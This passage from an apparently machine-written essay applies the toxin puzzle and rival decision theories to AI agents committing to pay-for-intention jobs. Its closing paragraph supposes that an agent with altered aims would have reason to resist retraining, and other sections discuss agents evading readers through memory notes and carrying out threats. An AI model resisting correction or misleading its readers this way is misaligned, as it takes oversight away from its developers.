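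Schwarz also doubts that the theory always does best by its own measure. In a case he calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably. The theory therefore recommends having children, which leaves him worse off than a causal decision theorist in his place. The commenter replied that the case fails if every ancestor followed the same reasoning, because the chain has to start somewhere. That objection applies only if the whole family reasoned alike, but Schwarz's case mentions only the father, who might have followed the theory without being certain to do so.

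Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, objects to the notion of fairness. He describes a demon who puts a million dollars in an opaque box if she has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. People disposed to take one box there do worse here. The two demons reward opposite dispositions, so Schwarz sees no reason to call only one of them unfair. For an AI agent, the counterpart might be a company that tests its agents and shuts down any that would spend 100 credits on a useless file. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this company judges an agent by what it does in a different problem. But a developer would still have to know whether its agents were more likely to face the company or the billionaire. Another commenter argued that offers that reward trustworthiness are common in real life and vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz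 suspects that such offers look common only if we assume that people care just about money, and not also about integrity and one another.

His technical objection is that if the agent's procedure in fact outputs "run", then supposing that it outputs "skip" means supposing something mathematically false, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what depends on a procedure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that skips the job, which is possible. Engineers who test a reader on many agents already do something like this, since they compare agents that skip the job with agents that run it. The comparison could still mislead an agent unless the other agents resemble it closely, as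 the data centre example shows.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to end the dispute by separating the question of which commitments to make from the question of whether the later act is rational. Everyone agrees that it would have been good to commit in advance, so the essay treats the theory as an answer to the first question and leaves the second open. Its author thinks the theory's recommendations stay the same, including in a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. A person must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill her, and taking the right one means hours of cleaning. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right box. In advance, she might well have accepted such a tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning, so the theory recommends that she take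 the left box.

Schwarz can accept much of this. He thinks that a rational agent might bind itself to take one box, if it could, and would then do so. But he says that such an agent would be blindly carrying out a plan, not making a decision. If he is right, policy selection shows what kind of agent would win the money in Kavka's puzzle, but it doesn't give an agent still deliberating at step 50 a reason to run the job.

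### Where policy selection and resolute choice disagree

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among the forerunners of their theory, and Schwarz thinks the theory closely resembles Gauthier's earlier work. An agent that plans to run the job, convinces an accurate reader and receives the credits should run the job on either view. The views differ when the plan, the payment or the agent changes:

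| Case | Resolute choice, using Gauthier's test | Policy selection |
|---|---|---|
| The reader examined the agent's code before it had made a plan, and paid | May skip the job | Run the job, if the reader is accurate enough |
| The reader wrongly refused to pay | Skip the job | Depends on what the reader checked |
| A different model makes the later choice | Skip the job | Skip the job, unless the verdict depended on the new model's procedure |

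If the reader examines the agent's code before the agent has made any plan, Gauthier's test permits the agent to skip the job, because it has no commitment to keep. Under policy selection, the agent runs the job whether or not it ever planned to, because the reader forecast what the agent's procedure would do with the credits in its account, and the agent is now running that procedure. This makes it much more important that the agent understands the reader correctly. Someone could give 1,000 credits to agents at random and tell each of them that an accurate forecast had earned the payment. An agent that believed this would spend 100 credits for nothing, while a resolute agent would be safe because it would find no record of having agreed to anything. Before it runs the job, an agent that follows policy selection needs evidence that a similar agent that was going to skip the job would probably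 not have received the credits.

If the agent is wrongly refused the credits, it drops its plan under Gauthier's test. Under policy selection, the result depends on what the reader checked. If the reader forecast only what the agent would do after receiving the credits, then what it does after a refusal doesn't affect the verdict, so it should run the job if paid and otherwise skip it and save its 100 credits.

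The result changes if the reader pays only for an unconditional intention, or only for agents whose copies run the job in both situations. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-pay rate of 0.05, always running the job is worth 800 credits, running it only when paid is worth 45, and never running it is worth 50. An agent that follows policy selection should therefore run the job even after the reader has wrongly refused to pay and the agent can see the mistake. This is a less deadly version of taking the box with the bomb. Gauthier's agent wouldn't do this for a single offer, so it would usually go unpaid. The agent that follows policy selection gets paid for more offers on average, but sometimes runs the job for nothing because the reader made a mistake.

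Suppose the company replaces the model running its agent at step 30, so that a different model reaches step 50 with the same credits, goals and plan file. Under Gauthier's view, the new model can skip the job without abandoning a commitment, because only the old model adopted the plan. A defender of resolute choice might reply that the agent is the whole system, including its files and account, and that this system did make a commitment, so the new model would have to run the job. The answer depends on what we count as the same agent, which Gauthier's farmers never had to consider.

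Under policy selection, the question of identity doesn't need an answer, because all that matters is whether the verdict at step 10 depended on the procedure the new model is running. If the conduct reader ran copies of the old model and knew nothing about the replacement, the new model's choice makes no difference to the forecast, so it should skip the job. If the reader knew about the replacement and tested the new model, the new model should run the job, even though it wasn't yet part of the agent when the reader paid.

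The intermediate cases are harder. The two models might have different weights but reason about offers like this in the same way, just as calculators of different designs give the same answer to the same sum. A forecast based on the old model would then also predict the new one fairly well, and the new model might have a reason to run the job. The strength of that reason depends on how much their reasoning overlaps, which perhaps neither model can judge. If they agree only because both happen to run most scheduled jobs, the new model is like the agents in the data centre and should skip the job.

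## Changing the agent so that it will drink

An agent that rejects both resolute choice and policy selection will see no reason to run the useless job once the credits are in its account. But before its intention is read, it may have an excellent reason to change itself into an agent that would run the job. Kavka made a similar argument in 1978, claiming that a good and rational agent might have to alter itself to form the intention to retaliate.

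### Making oneself worse for a good reason

Kavka first considers whether the defender could simply pledge to himself that he will retaliate, much as the agent in the later story mutters that she will drink. He allows that a few exceptional people could use such a pledge to give themselves a disposition to retaliate. But he denies that this would be a rational intention, because it would not come from their view of the reasons for acting. The defender therefore has to start a process that he hopes will change his beliefs and values. He has to treat himself as an object for outside influences to mould, which Kavka calls odd but not uncommon. A lazy but ambitious student does this by enrolling at a fine college and hoping to pick up the other students' habits.

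Kavka called the defender's position a "cruel dilemma", and Levy applies the phrase to the toxin puzzle. Tonight the agent can intend either to do what will be best for her tomorrow or not to do it.

One objection is that an attempt to change oneself would probably fail, so the defender would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that the defender can attempt the change and still bluff if it fails. In the toxin puzzle, an agent can bluff a text reader without needing to change, but it gains nothing by bluffing an accurate state reader.

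The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a deeper objection, that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because making a justified sacrifice would preserve one's integrity. Kavka replies that people can lose virtue without doing anything wrong, by starting a process they expect to make them less virtuous later.

Derek Parfit defended the parallel claim about rationality, that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his best-known example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational, so threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Parfit thinks the man is rational to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. He thinks the same of an islander who makes himself ignore threats and is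 then blown up for refusing to give up a coconut. On this view, it would be rational for Kavka's agent to take a pill that made her drink the toxin, if the contract allowed it, but drinking would still be irrational.

### Binding

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, show how much a rational agent can lose when it cannot commit itself. In one puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible. If she is sure that taking one piece will not influence her later choices, she does better to take it, whatever she does about the others. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and has to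 leave.

Eve might plan to stop after a million pieces, but if she can revise the plan, she will have a compelling reason to take the next piece. Kavka's agent has the same trouble with her midnight plan to drink. Both need to make their plans irrevocable or become people who follow them without thinking. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that rational people who can't do this may suffer for their "inability to self bind", not for any irrationality. If they are right, an agent that misses the million dollars has not reasoned badly.

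*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) says that binding could mean either having an extra option that takes the agent straight to the end of a plan, or having the willpower to carry out whatever it plans. An AI agent that sets a program to launch the job at step 50 is using an extra option. One that developers have trained to keep its plans has something like willpower. Willpower is no use to an agent that always maximises expected utility, because it would have to stop maximising to keep the plan.

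Meacham rejects the idea that a theory's bad results do not matter if they only befall agents who cannot bind themselves. An agent that can bind itself faces a different problem, and how well it would do there is irrelevant to the advice it needs here. He accepts the excuse only when no theory could do better without binding. But some theories can, including one that he constructs himself. It tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. The agent gives each complete strategy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation, the value

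sum over possible worlds *w* of (initial credence in *w*, given the strategy) × (initial utility of *w*)

and then does whatever the best strategy prescribes in its present situation. "Initial" refers to its beliefs and values at the start, before it learned anything about the credits.

With a conduct reader whose hit rate is 0.9 and false-pay rate is 0.05, Meacham's rule agrees with policy selection that the agent should run the job at step 50, because that strategy is worth 810 credits and never running the job is worth 50. Unlike Gauthier's theory, the rule does not require the agent to have made a plan. The result is close to that of updateless decision theory. However, the causal version of the rule requires that the strategy can influence the reading, which is impossible if the reader made its forecast before the agent existed.

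Meacham finds rules like this more attractive once the excuse about binding has gone, but he does not claim that his is the correct one, and he points out a drawback. An alcoholic believes that if she goes to her favourite bar for the atmosphere, she will probably start drinking. Under the rule she should go, because going and staying sober is the best strategy. An AI agent could make the same mistake. Suppose someone offers it 1,000 credits now in return for a deposit of 2,000, which it will lose if it fails to run a job costing 100. Accepting and running the job is worth 900 credits, so under the rule the agent should accept. But if its software loses track of half its jobs, it will lose 50 credits on average by accepting.

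### MacIntosh's answer to Gauthier

Duncan MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier should have changed the farmer's aims rather than his way of deliberating. Gauthier's farmer keeps his aims and adopts a way of deliberating that honours commitments, because it serves those aims. But once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the way of deliberating that best serves the farmer's aims is one that has him leave for Florida without returning the help. MacIntosh calls this the "reversion problem" in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013). Gauthier suggested in correspondence that a way of deliberating with this flaw could not be the most advantageous one. MacIntosh agrees, and infers that the best way of deliberating must change the farmer's aims.

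His alternative is to change the agent's aims first. He works this out for promises and nuclear threats, but it extends naturally to the offer of 1,000 credits. Before step 10, the agent wants credits and sees that it could get them if it wanted to run the job. So it comes to want to run any job it had to commit to running to improve its chance of credits, whether or not the credits arrive. Its other aims stay the same. It can now intend to run the job, because running it at step 50 will serve the aims it has then. At each stage the agent does what best serves its current aims, so step 2 of Kavka's argument is false.

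The new desire can be narrow, but it has to outweigh the 100-credit cost, as the formal test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* also requires.

The agent has no reason to go back to its old aims at step 11, since that would stop it from doing what it now wants. MacIntosh would release it only if it discovered that its commitment could never have influenced the other side, or if another change would better serve its new aims. So if a reader that demanded an unconditional intention wrongly refused to pay, this agent would still run the job, though Gauthier's test would allow it not to. MacIntosh's agent can therefore form the unconditional intention that Gauthier's agent could not form for a single offer. It can also make threats, and it will carry them out if they fail.

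MacIntosh's boldest claim is that a fully rational agent would need no hypnotist or pill to change its desires. They would change by themselves whenever a change would help satisfy them, just as its beliefs change when it gets new evidence. Kavka's agent would then win the million simply by being rational, and people who cannot change their desires this way would be to that extent irrational. This is hard to accept given Hieronymi's example of a witness who cannot believe that the butler is guilty merely because the belief would save her life. MacIntosh recognises the worry that failing to acquire a useful desire is unfortunate rather than irrational.

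MacIntosh replies that any theory with a fixed aim contradicts itself. Suppose an agent could serve its aim by causing itself to intend to act against that aim. The theory then requires the agent to cause the intention. But the theory also forbids the intention, so MacIntosh infers that it forbids causing it. This inference is the weak point, since Parfit would say that an intention can be irrational to have but rational to cause in oneself, which is his view of the drug case.

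There may also be limits on which aims a rational agent can adopt. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes the view that a genuinely rational agent cannot have senseless and destructive revenge among its ends, because rationality requires more than serving whatever ends one has. Someone with this view might say the same of wanting to drink poison for no benefit. MacIntosh's procedure would then be another case of making oneself irrational.

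His argument is more convincing when the agent has a reliable means of changing its desires, as an AI agent might. He compares two ways of committing oneself to retaliate: wearing an irremovable exoskeleton that will force one's finger onto the button, and taking a pill that makes one want to retaliate. Pressing the button is an action, rather than mere behaviour, only in the case of the pill, because the person's own desires lead to it.

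### Four ways to change an AI agent

MacIntosh's comparison and Kavka's view that intentions rest on reasons the agent sees for the act both help to sort the changes that an AI agent or its developer could make. An exoskeleton clearly corresponds to a program that launches the job automatically, but other changes are harder to classify.

It is also unclear which of these changes Kavka's contract would forbid. It bans outside incentives, hypnotists and forgetting the main facts, and the list ends with "and so forth". But it does not forbid a character that the agent already has, since people who never release themselves from their own promises may be able to win. If a developer had trained the agent, a year before the offer, to keep its commitments, the agent would already have such a character. An agent that arranged the same training after hearing the offer would be doing something much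 closer to hiring a hypnotist.

| Change | Would the contract forbid it? | Intention or mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Probably, if the agent arranged it after the offer | Intention, if the agent sees the instruction as a reason |
| Note in memory | Probably not, unless it hides the facts | Neither, unless later steps act on it |
| Further training | Probably, if the agent arranged it after the offer | Intention, if it changes what the agent values |
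| Outside penalty | Yes | Intention |

**Instruction in the prompt.** A developer might write, "Carry out any plan that you have accepted payment for." An agent that cares about following its developer's instructions would then have a reason to run the job, so it could intend to run it. A text reader would see the instruction, and a state reader might find an ordinary plan to do something useful. Both could be wrong about step 50 if the developer deletes the instruction at step 11. A conduct reader would be right only if the instruction were also deleted from its copies at step 11.

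**Note in memory.** The agent could write, "Run the job at step 50 and do not reconsider." This is like a promise to oneself, which Kavka's contract allows but which rarely helps. A text reader would probably pay for the note. A state reader would need more than the note, because an agent that expects to ignore it has not formed the intention. If the agent doesn't mention the payment in the note and writes instead that a customer needs the file, it may well run the job on purpose at step 50, but only because it has arranged to forget the main facts.

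**Further training.** Training could give the agent a desire to keep its commitments, or a habit of launching any job that its plan file lists. The desire would support an intention even on Kavka's strict view, while the habit is closer to the exoskeleton. Engineers could distinguish the two by telling the agent that the billionaire had made the offer as a joke and never had a reader. An agent with MacIntosh's desire should then drop the job, but one with the habit would launch it anyway. Training also alters the internal states that a state reader relies on, so the engineers would have to check again that their probe worked.

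If an outside penalty means the agent will lose a deposit of 2,000 credits unless it runs the job, it has an excellent reason to run it, and any accurate reader should find an ordinary intention to do so. The contract must therefore forbid such penalties because they give the agent a reason to drink, which it has to lack for the case to be a puzzle, and not because they produce fake intentions.

### When a different session reads the note

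Many AI agents spread a long task over several sessions. In each new session, the agent starts without the earlier transcript and knows only what the files contain. Suppose the agent accepts the offer and wins the credits in session A. Session B then starts at step 40, and the agent finds the note from session A.

Arntzenius and his co-authors describe a version of the apple puzzle in which an infinite series of advisors sit in separate cubicles, and each decides about one piece on Eve's behalf. Advisor 37 knows that he cannot influence the others, so he advises her to take piece 37. They all reason this way, so Eve takes every piece and loses the Garden, although each advisor was trying only to help her. Sessions can undo each other's plans in the same way, even when they share the same goals. If B treats the note as a mere report that A planned to run the job, B will ask what is best now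 and skip the job.

Unlike the advisors, A can influence B through the note. Kavka listed a defender's own future selves among the agents to whom the defender might hand over a threat, and B is something like a future self of A. But whether A can intend to run the job depends on whether B's act counts as A's. If it doesn't, A can intend only that the job will run, as a manager can intend that a colleague will lock up. The billionaire wouldn't pay for that, because the prize is for intending to drink the toxin oneself.

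Bratman's account suggests a way to judge this without first settling whether A and B are the same agent. B is keeping A's intention if it treats the job as its own settled plan, makes other plans around it, and doesn't reconsider it just because the payment has arrived. B would not do this if A had decided against the job. If B runs the job only because it obeys every line in the file, it has formed a new intention for a different reason. If a scheduler runs the job while B is doing something else, no agent has kept an intention.

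A newer version of the model might understand the note and still have no policy of honouring it. A reader that examined only A would then provide little information about step 50. Engineers could deal with this by running copies of the agent through the changes of session and model, giving them only the files the real agent would have.

The note can also mislead a reader that looks for cheating. Kavka thought that a group that decides collectively would find it hard to bluff. Likewise, if later sessions obey whatever the file contains, A can cheat only by writing an instruction to skip the job, which a text reader could find. But if later sessions judge everything afresh, A can cheat without writing anything, so a reader that finds no sign of cheating in the file has learned very little until it knows how later sessions treat their notes.

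### Acting, becoming and building

Much of the dispute about the toxin comes from treating the question of what to do at drinking time as though it were the question of what sort of agent to become. The writers in this debate answer the two questions in different combinations. Applied to the toxin, with no contract in the way, their views come out roughly like this:

| | Drink after the money arrives? | Become an agent that will drink? |
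|---|---|---|
| Kavka | No | Yes, if it can |
| Parfit | No | Yes, even if this makes it irrational |
| Arntzenius and colleagues | No, unless already bound | Yes, by binding itself |
| Gauthier | Yes, if the plan has left it better off | Yes, by deliberating differently |
| MacIntosh | Yes, once it wants to | Yes, by changing its aims |
| Meacham's rule | Yes | No change needed |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | No change needed |

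Nearly all of these philosophers agree that it is better to be an agent that will drink. They disagree about whether drinking is rational when the time comes, and this matters for an agent that has to form the intention on its own. An agent that agrees with Parfit needs something like his drug to form it, while for other agents accepting Gauthier's argument is enough.

A developer has to decide what to build. Nobody in the table sets out to answer that question, though Kavka comes closest with his machines programmed to retaliate. The developer does not have to intend to drink anything, so neither the reason constraint nor the belief constraint prevents it from building an agent that will run the job. It also doesn't have to decide whether running the job is rational. But it has to consider every situation the agent will meet, and the agent's interests may differ from the developer's.

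Suppose the developer can train an agent to keep commitments that it has received payment for. With the conduct reader above, each offer is then worth 810 credits instead of 50, a gain of 760. If the training also makes the agent run other useless jobs at 100 credits each, eight such jobs per offer wipe out the gain. A narrow disposition is therefore worth much more than a general reluctance to drop plans. The calculation also depends on whom the agent is likely to meet. Schwarz's vengeful demon, for example, rewards the opposite disposition.

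Making an agent carry out its threats is far riskier than making it drink the toxin, where the worst result is a wasted job. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking a killing, as when someone drives a sick person to hospital dangerously fast, from risking a deliberate killing, as when a mild young man joins a violent gang. A developer whose agent will carry out threats that have failed to deter takes the second kind of risk on behalf of everyone the agent might harm. The developer therefore has good reason to prefer an agent that keeps the assurances Gauthier defends to one that also carries out the threats MacIntosh defends, even if MacIntosh has the better theory of rationality.

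The developer may also want to correct the agent later. Kavka argued that someone with a corrupt but useful intention to retaliate may be wrong to reform, because reforming would remove the protection it provides. By the same reasoning, an agent whose aims had changed in MacIntosh's way would have a reason to resist any retraining that restored its old aims before step 50. To avoid this, the developer could build an agent that keeps its commitments unless its developers release it. A reader with information about this arrangement would count it as a chance that the agent will reconsider. With a 1% chance that the developers would step in, and the reader's chance of paying falling linearly as before, the value of each offer would drop only from 810 credits to about 803.
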